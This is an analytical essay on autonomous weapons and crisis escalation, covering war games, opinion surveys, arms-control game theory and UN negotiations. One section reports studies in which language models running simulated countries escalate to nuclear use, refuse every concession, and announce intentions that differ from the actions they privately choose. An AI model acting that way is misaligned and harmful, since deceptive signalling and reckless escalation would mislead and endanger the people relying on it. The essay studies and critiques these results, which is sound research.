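All these dangers depend on commanders giving their weapons that much freedom in a crisis, and Horowitz gives reasons to think that many won't. Armed forces want weapons that work properly, not ones that may start a war by accident. They test new equipment thoroughly and like to keep full control of it, especially if it can cause mass destruction. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options when a conflict may escalate, which is a problem for the theory of commitment because under that theory they should do so.

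In keeping with this view, the general in charge of the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles said in 2016 that he wanted the new B-21 bomber to have a crew, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia is the main exception. President Putin spoke in 2018 of an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a large nuclear weapon, though Horowitz notes controversy over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment.

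Horowitz thinks a nuclear state's choice about automation depends mainly on its confidence in its *second-strike capability*, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept risks from automation that a more secure state has little reason to take. He suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might be more tempted, and attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons partly to the weakness of its conventional forces.

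His argument and the *F*/*S* threshold both imply more danger from states with vulnerable forces. Such a state has a high *S*, so it will strike on weaker evidence of an attack, and it also has more reason to automate its response. The danger may therefore be much greater between two insecure rivals than between two secure ones with the same technology. A powerful state that makes its rival's forces easier to destroy could cause the reckless automation it fears.

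Caution may also vary over time. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. If AI improves very slowly, commanders will leave it out of important systems, and if it improves very fast, it may be reliable by the time they use it. He sees the greatest danger in between, when commanders are enthusiastic enough to deploy it but engineers have not yet fixed its faults. He acknowledges that this framework is mostly theoretical, because there is very little evidence of how states will use AI in nuclear forces.

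His case for caution is weaker for conventional weapons, and he seems to agree. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, an account of a seminar he gave, he saw "some risk" in automating early warning but a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional autonomy. A general who would never let a computer launch a nuclear missile may let one defend a ship. Testing can reassure commanders about faults in their own weapon without showing how it will interact with a rival's, so a careful navy could field boats that had passed every test and still be surprised when they first met an adversary's.

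Automation can also make leaders slower to attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that machine speed and automation bias could cause unintended escalation, but they expect well-used autonomy to reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. Software that recognised a missile launch two minutes earlier would give leaders two more minutes to find out whether it was real. A state can get this benefit by automating detection, without delegating any decision to attack.

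### When the casualty is a machine

Autonomy may also calm a crisis because people care less about losing a machine than a person. In one of Leys's scenarios, China announces that it will police the airspace over disputed islands, and the United States sends patrols to challenge the claim. A Chinese drone harasses an American fighter that is flying with four autonomous escorts. One escort's software classifies the drone as a danger to the fighter. The drone is too close to shoot, so the escort rams it. Each government accuses the other of recklessness, but no pilot has died, so both are probably less likely to escalate than if one had.

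Leys supports this with two incidents from 2016. In January, Iran detained ten American sailors in the Persian Gulf, and there was an outcry in the United States. In December, China seized an American underwater drone, and the public hardly reacted. The comparison is suggestive but loose, since the incidents involved different countries. The drone also mattered less because it had no crew, which would be equally true of a drone steered remotely by a person.

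The same calm may tempt leaders to send patrols they would otherwise have kept at home, so Leys expects crises to become "more likely but less dangerous". Whether war becomes more likely depends on which effect is larger. Suppose two countries have four incidents a year between piloted aircraft, each with a 1 percent chance of starting a war, for a total risk of about 4 percent. If machines replace the pilots and each incident has only a 0.2 percent chance, the total risk would be about 2.4 percent with twelve incidents a year and about 6 percent with thirty.

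An autonomous weapon can also give leaders an excuse not to retaliate. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying several prominent politicians. Russia says that the targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey demands that its NATO allies respond. The United States doesn't want a war with Russia, and because nobody is clearly to blame, it can treat the attack as a possible accident and call for inspections instead.

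The excuse works only if the other government wants to accept it. Leys concedes that leaders may hold a weapon's owner responsible anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility. Horowitz notes that it is hard to convince anyone that a software failure was an accident. A state could also order a deliberate attack and blame the software. The more often that seemed to happen, the less useful the excuse would be after a real malfunction.

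Autonomous weapons can also make a crisis harder to end. In Leys's last scenario, an autonomous American aircraft fires first on the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system. The clash destroys both machines and their logs, which might have shown what happened. In the war that follows, each side destroys much of the other's communications. The United States has already sent a few autonomous submersibles into the South China Sea with orders to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Two weeks later the two countries agree to a ceasefire, but the news doesn't reach the submersibles, and one of them sinks a cruiser. American officials have to admit that they can't call off the others until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

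To make peace, a country has to convince its enemy that the attacks will stop. The guns on the disputed reef deterred a landing because nobody could call them off, but the owner of such a weapon cannot keep a promise to cease fire. One remedy is to have the weapon disarm itself after a fixed time. If the submersibles had done so after ten days, the cruiser would have survived the ceasefire. But an enemy that learned of the limit could have kept its ships in port until the eleventh day.

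## What have war games, surveys and simulations found?

Much of the argument so far rests on logic, analogies and invented scenarios. Researchers have looked for better evidence by having people play war games about crises, asking the public what it would support, and putting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries.

### War games with people

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which players fought a conventional conflict with autonomous weapons. The players used different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment, much as Schelling's theory would suggest. The speed of the machines also led to unintended escalation.

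The players' use of the settings is evidence about how people behave, although a real rival would have trouble seeing a software setting. The unintended escalation is weaker evidence, because no real machines were fighting. The people running a war game decide how fast the weapons shoot and at what, so the result may partly reflect those decisions. RAND called its report exploratory and drew these lessons from a single game. Without a second game in which people approved every attack, it is hard to say how much of the escalation came from autonomy.

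RAND also considered how each side's mix of humans and machines might matter. A machine will probably be worse than a person at understanding the other side's signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. If a government withdraws its ships to show restraint, an automated opponent may not respond where a human one would. RAND suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits Sterbenz and Trager's argument about risking soldiers' lives. But it found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

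The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which national security professionals responded to the shooting down of either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who had lost a drone were more restrained. This supports Leys's view that crises are less dangerous when the loss is a machine rather than a person. But the drones in these games had remote pilots, so the games did not test the effect of removing human approval. A government that believed a rival's software had attacked without orders might respond differently.

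### Knowing or not knowing about a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, describes games that the CSIS Futures Lab ran in early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played the leaders of Green State, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, which were about equal to Green's. The other knew that Purple used AI, but not how much or for what. Everything else was the same, and Purple followed a script that escalated the crisis in each of three rounds.

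In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24, ranging from diplomacy to military pressure. The groups chose similar mixes of responses, which were about equally severe on average. Purple then struck an airfield and a naval base, and in the last round it attacked targets across the region, including Green's early-warning radars. After each attack, players rated the nuclear risk of their own response on a six-point scale. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly in either round.

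The groups did differ significantly in how hard they hit back with conventional weapons in the last round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't chose heavier ones, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate".

CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities had not changed how players managed the crisis or judged the nuclear risk. But the games never varied that balance, since no player faced a rival known to be ahead in AI or known to have none. They tested only the effect of knowing the rival's AI capabilities, and they were too small to establish that knowing had no effect. If two thirds of the answers on a six-point scale normally fall within a point of the average, a study of this size would detect a difference between the two groups' averages four times out of five only if it were about a full point or more.

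The heavier strikes should also be interpreted cautiously, because the players discussed the crisis within their groups and one persuasive officer could have influenced several answers. Still, a state facing autonomous weapons will usually be in the position of the group that didn't know, and not knowing seems to have made that group more willing to use force. It also affected the first round, when about 60 percent of that group's choices were of middling severity, compared with 36 percent in the other group, because the players wanted to test how Purple would react. They also sent more reconnaissance, though they worried that Purple's software might mistake it for preparation for an attack. Trying to find out whether a rival has delegated may therefore be risky in itself.

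Neither group could choose whether its own weapons needed human approval, and Purple's "AI" was only described in a briefing. The games therefore provide some evidence about how officials behave when unsure of a rival's AI, but none about whether they would delegate in response or whether one automated force's actions would trigger another's.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists weaknesses that most war games share. Organisers can run a game only a few times, players' backgrounds differ and their moods change from day to day, and games encourage people to act when real leaders might wait. This bias towards action probably made both CSIS groups more aggressive, but it doesn't explain why one struck harder than the other. The article also argues that war games are useful partly because they show how people reach decisions. On that view, the players' reasons for striking harder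 may be more useful than the statistical test.

### Does the public want to match a rival?

Ministers and officers who want autonomous weapons often point to their rivals, so it matters whether this argument persuades voters. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, most Americans opposed such weapons, as did most of the military personnel who responded. She describes the results in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016).

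Michael Horowitz then tested how firm this opposition was. In his survey experiment, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), some respondents read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He compared their answers with those of people who read no such claims and found that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a Colgate Maroon-News report on a lecture he gave, adds that people were also more supportive if told that other nations were developing the weapons, and that Horowitz said moral qualms then "go away".

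Horowitz used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country. Carpenter also objected that he had tested only conditions favourable to the weapons. He replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that her survey had already established opposition to the weapons, so he wanted to see whether favourable information could reduce it. He agreed that telling people the weapons worked worse than others would probably increase opposition, and claimed only that opinion depends on how the issue is presented.

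Larger surveys have since found a similar shift. Brookings polled 2,000 American internet users in August 2018 about developing AI for warfare. According to *Adopting AI* (2023), 30 percent supported it, rising to 45 percent if adversaries were already developing such weapons. A more recent Gallup survey asked specifically about AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39 percent of Americans supported developing them and 48 percent were opposed. If other nations developed them first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent.

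The rival's choice therefore turned a minority in favor into a majority, but only about one American in seven changed sides. If nobody who already supported the weapons turned against them, 39 percent wanted them whatever other countries did, and about 32 percent opposed them either way. In game theory terms, developing the weapons is the dominant choice for the first group, and restraint is dominant for the second. Only the 14 percent or so who came to support the weapons when others had them think like players in a stag hunt. Horowitz's remark about moral qualms fits this group better than the public as a whole.

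In both polls, someone who had just said no and was then asked "but what if our adversaries have them?" may have taken the question as a hint that a reasonable person would reconsider. *AI on the Battlefield?* reduces this problem by using an experiment within a survey of 2,500 Americans. Learning that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased respondents' support for such weapons. The paper interprets this as evidence that concern for security can override opposition to a taboo weapon. But fear of attack is an odd explanation for why allies' programmes had an effect. Some respondents may instead have concluded that a weapon is more acceptable, or more useful, if other countries want it. Learning about other countries' programmes did not affect support for international limits, so people can favour matching a rival and still want an agreement that would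 make matching unnecessary.

The type of enemy may matter less to public support than the weapons the enemy has. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment that Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support did not differ significantly whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target influenced people in similar ways in all four countries.

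For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. They asked about six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular in every country. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible reason is that they regard military AI as dangerous but necessary because other countries will have it. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. These are correlations, and the survey did not test whether a rival's weapons change people's support.

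Nearly all these questions concern developing a weapon, not letting it attack without approval. Americans seem to distinguish between the two. In a survey by ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, only 21 percent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent wanted to research them without deploying them. Seventy-one percent agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. These answers are closer to support for a latent capability than for delegation, although a weapon that is only being researched could not be switched on as quickly as the ones Carns wants.

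In the surveys, researchers also told people what other countries were doing. The results therefore show how much a claim about a rival can sway voters who accept it, but not whether voters can tell a true claim from a false one.

### Language models in command

The studies described so far concern people deciding whether to delegate or how to respond to a rival's machines. Other researchers have asked what a machine would do if governments let it make decisions in a crisis.

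In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a language model run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model then described the consequences. They tested five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started some games with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no conflict. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. The countries they ran tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

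The study's main weakness is that the same model played all eight countries in each game, with no human players for comparison. Rivera and colleagues warn that their instructions to the models probably influenced the results. One of the five models, an early version of GPT-4, lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so they reported its results separately.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts who had played the same two-move crisis between the United States and China. Models and people agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or state the team's decision directly. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences, and their simulated discussions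 contained little real exchange. It is therefore risky to treat a model's answer as a forecast of what a group of officers would do, or as a fixed property of the model.

Newer models have played longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side forecast what the other would do, then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

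In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of actions. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

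Payne's rules probably encouraged some of this. The games had winners and losers, the models received descriptions of their leaders' personalities, and one leader was described as unpredictable. In some scenarios, a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. A human player with those instructions might also have been reluctant to make concessions, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

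His finding about deadlines is more relevant to testing a delegated decision-maker. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models. In scenarios with a deadline, it won six games out of eight, and the median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic nuclear strike. Other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed to the change. Still, an armed force that tested such a model only in exercises without deadlines could badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis with an ultimatum.

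The games also included occasional accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and only the affected side knew it was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Twice, an accident turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war, and once Gemini chose it deliberately.

### Did mutual credibility speed up the escalation?

Payne argues that two sides may both escalate with confidence when each finds the other highly credible, whereas strategists usually expect threats to keep the peace when both sides believe them. His evidence comes from the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

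| Players | Credibility on both sides | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Two copies of Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The Claude game fits the argument, but the other two do not. The copies of GPT-5.2 found each other as credible as the copies of Claude did, but went no further than nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The copies of Gemini, which found each other least credible, took their first nuclear step soonest. The scenarios also differed, with Claude's game about a rising power challenging a declining one and GPT-5.2's about an alliance. Three games can't separate the effect of credibility from the effects of the model and the scenario.

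The evidence better supports the narrower point that what matters is which actions others believe a side will take. In the open-ended games, opponents relied on GPT-5.2's announcements because it usually followed through on them, but it announced restraint, and they took advantage of that. A state known to keep human control could have the same problem in a prisoner's dilemma or in chicken, though not in a stag hunt.

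### The same dilemma, different models

*GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 scenarios of several kinds, including the prisoner's dilemma about limiting autonomous strike drones described earlier. Cobben, Huang and colleagues gave the scenarios to 15 language models. In the drone scenario, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits. They differed in other scenarios too. The table shows how often selected models chose what was best for both sides together.

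| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash usually defects in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in the stag hunt, roughly as a self-interested player who trusts the other side would. GPT-5.2 does the reverse, cooperating nearly twice as often in the prisoner's dilemma as in the stag hunt.

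A defence ministry might not want a high-scoring model. The benchmark counts a choice as correct if it maximises the two sides' combined payoff, so a model that always accepts limits does well even though its own country would suffer if the rival cheated. Two countries that both relied on copies of Claude Opus 4.5 would nearly always avoid the arms race, but if one relied on Grok instead, it would usually accelerate while the other held back. Models scored 6 points lower on average against a different model than against a copy of themselves, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

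The models' choices also depended on how the researchers presented the problem. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models chose what was best for both sides less often, by about 11 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose mutual defection, the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, about 91 percent of the time. An officer who describes a crisis to a model in words might therefore get different advice than one who enters only a table of payoffs.

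Promises sometimes made matters worse. In the game of chicken, models often drove straight on when told that the other side had agreed to swerve. Crashes rose from 6 percent of games to 38 percent with a contract and 26 percent after an exchange of messages. A trusted mediator who privately advised each side worked best across all the games, raising the share of choices that were best for both by 31 percentage points.

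An AI model, GPT-5.1, both wrote the scenarios and checked their quality, which is a weakness. Two people who sorted a sample of 30 agreed on the type of game in 26 of them, so the scenarios are fairly clear. But each one specifies for the model how good or bad every outcome would be, which is what real governments are most unsure about.

The scores above describe particular versions, and a newer model from the same company may behave differently. Developers have replaced all the models that Rivera and colleagues used. Payne's three also have successors: GPT-6 Astra for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for Sonnet 4, and Gemini 3.8 for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast have been replaced too, and Grok's provider withdrew that model before Cobben, Huang and colleagues could repeat their tests. The more lasting result is that models differ widely and respond strongly to framing, so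 a state cannot assume that an AI will be either cautious or aggressive.

### From simulated leaders to real weapons

The usual danger with a ship's gun in automatic mode is that it will misidentify something, since it doesn't reason about its reputation or the enemy's opinions. The language-model studies contain no radar tracks, camera images or decoys, so the high rate of nuclear use in Payne's study can't be used to estimate how often a drone would attack the wrong truck. Engineers have to measure that by testing the drone against known targets, under jamming and in poor light, and counting its mistakes.

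The simulations are more informative about decisions higher up the chain of command. If a language model advised on whether to answer an attack, and officers usually approved its advice, its sensitivity to deadlines or wording could affect the course of a war even if a person approved every strike. The simulations would also be relevant to a group of drones if a language model planned its attacks. An order to clear a strait by dawn, for example, would give the model a deadline, and Payne's results are a reason to test what it does as dawn approaches.

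The war games and surveys are about people, so they bear more directly on the choice to delegate than the simulations do. But no published experiment seems to test whether people match a rival's decision to delegate. A simple one could put officers in command of a flotilla and have them decide, for each weapon, whether a person must approve its attacks. Different officers would be told that there was a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance that the rival's weapons were attacking without approval. If more officers delegated as that chance rose, they would be treating the situation as a stag hunt. If fewer did, they would be treating it as chicken, and if the chance made no difference, they would be treating one choice as dominant. Their choices might well differ between the ship's gun and drones that search for targets.

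## Can rivals agree to keep humans in the decision?

In a prisoner's dilemma, two rivals who choose only once will both delegate, even if they promised not to and would both be better off if both kept human control. But rival states choose repeatedly over many years, and a state that breaks a promise this year may be worse off for it later.

### When a promise is worth keeping

Suppose the two sides play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every year. Each gets 0 if both keep human control and −3 if both delegate. A side that delegates alone gets 3, and its rival gets −5. Each side promises to keep human control until it catches the other delegating, and to delegate permanently after that. The threat is believable because a side that has caught its rival does better by delegating too (−3) than by keeping human control (−5).

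Whether the threat works depends on how much a government cares about the future. Let *d* be the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. If *d* is 0.8, a gain of 10 next year is worth 8 today, and the same gain in two years is worth 6.4. A government may have a low *d* if its ministers expect to lose office soon or if it doubts its country will survive.

If the rival finds out after one year, the cheat gains 3 once and then loses 3 every year. Those losses are worth 3*d*/(1 − *d*) today, which is at least the one-time gain of 3 if *d* is at least 0.5. If discovery takes *n* years, the cheat gains 3 a year until then, and restraint holds only if *d*ⁿ is at least 0.5.

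| Years until the rival finds out | Lowest *d* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Other changes help less. When discovery takes five years, halving the gain from cheating lowers the weight rivals must place on the future only from 0.87 to 0.80. Making mutual delegation 50% worse (−4.5 instead of −3) lowers it to 0.83. A punishment worse than −5 wouldn't be believable, because the victim would do better to tolerate the cheating. Rivals who want an agreement to last should therefore work first on finding violations sooner.

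Under permanent retaliation, one false accusation ends the agreement. If the chance of a false accusation is 5 percent each year, the chance that the agreement will collapse within ten years is 40 percent. The sides could instead retaliate for three years and then return to human control. If a violation is discovered after one year, this requires a weight of 0.54 instead of 0.50, a small increase in exchange for being able to recover from a mistake.

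In a stag hunt, neither side needs the threat of retaliation, because a side that delegates alone does worse than if it had kept human control. Each side still needs to know that the other is keeping human control, so quick and reliable evidence is useful in that game too.

### Checking who chose the target

Inspectors can't verify an agreement by counting weapons, because a weapon that waits for approval may look just like one that doesn't. Altmann and Sauer suggest checking individual attacks afterwards. They draw on a scheme that Altmann worked out with Mark Gubrud in 2013:

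1. Each weapon system keeps a record of the sensor data and commands that pass between it and its operators.
2. When the command to attack goes out, a sealed device computes a *hash* of the record and stores it with the time. A hash is a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the record.
3. The state keeps the record itself, so its rivals learn nothing from most attacks.
4. If another state suspects that a weapon attacked without approval, it can ask for the record. The owner gives an encrypted copy to an international monitoring organisation, which can check it against the hash.

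Altmann and Sauer call the device a "glass box" because, unlike an aircraft's black box, its hardware and software would be open to everyone.

The hash would stop a government from adding a human approval to the record after a scandal. It wouldn't prove that the record was true, since software could send a false approval just before the attack. Even a real approval may come from someone who had no time to look at the target. A government could also build some weapons without the device. There would be nothing to check until a weapon attacked and somebody became suspicious, so a state that secretly prepared in peacetime to delegate might go undetected until a war began.

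The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which carried a different warhead and looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads emitted, and experts on both sides could check the measurements themselves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), which describes this case, finds no comparable test for AI. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a neural network, but not well enough to convince every expert, let alone a suspicious government.

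They propose research into monitoring the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI, with tamper-resistant equipment. They hypothesize, but have not tested, that greater computing power is more reliably linked to greater danger in military AI than in AI generally. Even if they are right, such monitoring would reveal more about large systems that plan battles than about drones that attack trucks. Such drones need only small models, so a state could probably stay under any plausible limit on computing power and still delegate combat decisions to them.

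### Inspections that reveal too much

Finding violations sooner usually requires closer inspection, which can expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. An inspector who reads a drone's software to confirm that it waits for a person might also learn which decoys fool it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that they help the other side attack. Sometimes no inspection can meet both conditions. In one of their cases, Iraq's rulers after the 1991 Gulf War had reason to fear that inspectors looking for banned weapons would also help the United States find targets.

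The repeated game can show how such a deal fails. Suppose that while the agreement lasts, each side loses *s* a year because of what inspectors learn. Restraint then holds if *d*ⁿ is at least 3/(6 − *s*). The numbers in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Years until discovery | Yearly loss from revealed secrets | Lowest *d* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side relies on its own spies | 5 | 0 | 0.87 |
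| Each side hands over records of suspicious attacks | 3 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Inspectors read all targeting software | 1 | 2.5 | 0.86 |

Two governments with a weight of 0.85 could sustain only the middle arrangement, and two with a weight of 0.80 couldn't sustain any of the three. If inspections cost each side more than 3 a year, both would be better off delegating.

The glass box partly avoids this problem because each state hands over its records only when someone challenges a particular attack. But a rival could challenge attacks just to learn how the weapon works, so the monitoring organisation would have to report whether a person had approved each attack without passing on the sensor data. Fujimoto and Benz likewise want states to agree on which parts of a system inspectors may see and how to protect the rest.

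### A simulated limit on autonomy

Even if rivals could enforce a limit perfectly, the stronger one might not want it. In *Modelling a Race for Autonomy*, a master's thesis published by the Dutch research organisation TNO, Wilmes (2023) simulated two imaginary countries over 30 years. Country A is richer and starts with more and better autonomous weapons. Country B has a smaller but faster-growing economy and assigns fewer people to each weapon, which Wilmes attributes to lower ethical standards. Each country estimates how many weapons the other has and how good they are, decides how large a lead it wants, and buys more if it falls short.

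Wilmes ran the model thousands of times with different starting values. She counted an arms race whenever either country's defence spending, as a share of its economy, rose by more than half within five years. The winner was the country whose weapons, measured by number times effectiveness, had the higher total at the end.

She then capped autonomy at level 5 on a ten-level scale. A system at that level carries out its own suggestions only after a person approves them, which is roughly human control as defined here. In different sets of runs, the cap applied from the start, from year 15, or as soon as either country reached level 5.

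| Limit on autonomy | Runs with an arms race | Races that A wins | Other runs that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% |
| From the start | 24% | 10% | 50% |
| From year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Once either country reaches level 5 | 32% | 10% | 48% |

Wilmes concludes that the limits hurt A. Better weapons can let a country feel safe with fewer of them, but once neither country can make its weapons more autonomous, the two compete mainly in numbers, and A wins a smaller share of the races.

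Her table supports the shift to numbers better than it supports the harm to A. The limits also make races less common, and A does better when there is no race. Across all runs, A wins about 40 percent without a limit and 36 to 40 percent with one. A loses a race in about 30 percent of runs without a limit and 22 to 29 percent with one. A limit from the start makes races far less common and leaves A about as likely to come out ahead.

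Some of the results follow from how Wilmes set up the two countries. Weapons with less autonomy need more operators, and A's baseline is 0.5 to 10 operators per weapon, compared with 0.01 to 2 for B. A also pays each operator more, so the cap on autonomy raises A's costs more than B's. Neither country faces a limit on how many weapons it may buy. Wilmes doubts that such a limit would work, because armed forces can adapt civilian drones quickly.

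The percentages may not apply to real countries, because in two thirds of the races without a limit, at least one country spent more than 46 percent of its national income on defence. The model also assumes that nobody cheats, and it leaves out diplomacy and war. It therefore omits what may be the main benefit of a limit, a lower risk that two automated forces will start a war by accident. A might accept a slightly worse chance of winning the competition in return for that lower risk.

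A did best in the simulation when it cut off B's money, skilled workers and critical parts each time B caught up. Races then occurred in only 10 percent of runs, and A won 87 percent of them. But Wilmes assumed that these measures always succeeded, and she points out that Dutch chips have turned up in Iranian drones despite sanctions.

Arms races were more common when the countries reacted quickly to each other's purchases, and Wilmes suggests that a third party should try to calm the countries down. But in the repeated game, a quick reaction helps deter cheating. The two findings are compatible if rivals react quickly only to violations of an agreed limit, not to every new weapon.

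### The talks at the United Nations

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block a decision. In December 2021, Russia, the United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021), the members let their expert group continue without a concrete goal.

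They went a little further in the early hours of 21 November 2026, at the end of the convention's Seventh Review Conference. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating firmer rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several formal meetings were cancelled that week because of Russian objections over procedure.

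No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution that the International Committee of the Red Cross describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. But such resolutions don't bind states, and a treaty would bind only those that join it. In 2021 diplomats warned that a ban would be of little use if the countries developing autonomous weapons stayed out. If two rivals both stay out, a treaty changes their incentives only indirectly, for example if allies or suppliers punish them for delegating, which raises *c*, the cost of a side's own delegation.

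Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). This is consistent with the reports that some of its drones choose their own targets, because in a prisoner's dilemma a side can delegate and still prefer that neither side did.

The expert group will also have to decide whether to restrict owning autonomous weapons or using them autonomously. Under its September text, a limit on ownership would cover ships' guns even when their automatic mode is off, and few navies would give those guns up. A limit on use could let navies keep them but would be much harder to check.

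### Blinding lasers and submarines

In 1995, members of the same convention banned a new weapon, lasers designed to blind people permanently. Altmann and Sauer see that ban as a model because it outlaws a particular military practice and leaves laser technology free for other uses. A ban on delegating combat decisions could likewise leave armies free to use AI for navigation or for finding mines.

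The laser ban has no inspections and probably needs them less. Armies had many other ways to put an enemy soldier out of action, so blinding lasers offered only a small advantage. In the four-case model, *a* and *l* were both small, so a state could refuse to use the weapon even if it suspected that its enemy might.

Submarines offered a much larger advantage. In 1930 the leading naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. They restated the rule in a 1936 protocol, which Germany joined. To obey it, a submarine usually had to surface, giving up the concealment that made it useful. Even a lightly armed merchant ship could then sink it, and its victim could radio for help. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia*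 without warning. Germany then lifted its remaining restrictions in stages. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

Everyone could see these violations, so quick discovery isn't enough by itself. Governments fighting for survival care little about an agreement's future value, and threats of retaliation deter less when both sides are already doing each other as much damage as they can.

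A rule that a person must approve every attack would probably resemble the submarine rule when applied to drones under heavy jamming, because it would forbid attacks just when the link had failed and delegation was most useful. For border guns in peacetime, it would be closer to the laser ban, because there is time to wait for a guard and little to gain by firing sooner. Drone pilots who can use fibre-optic cables would also find the rule easier to obey. Negotiators may therefore do better to start with weapons and places where requiring human approval is only a small military disadvantage than with a ban on all delegation.

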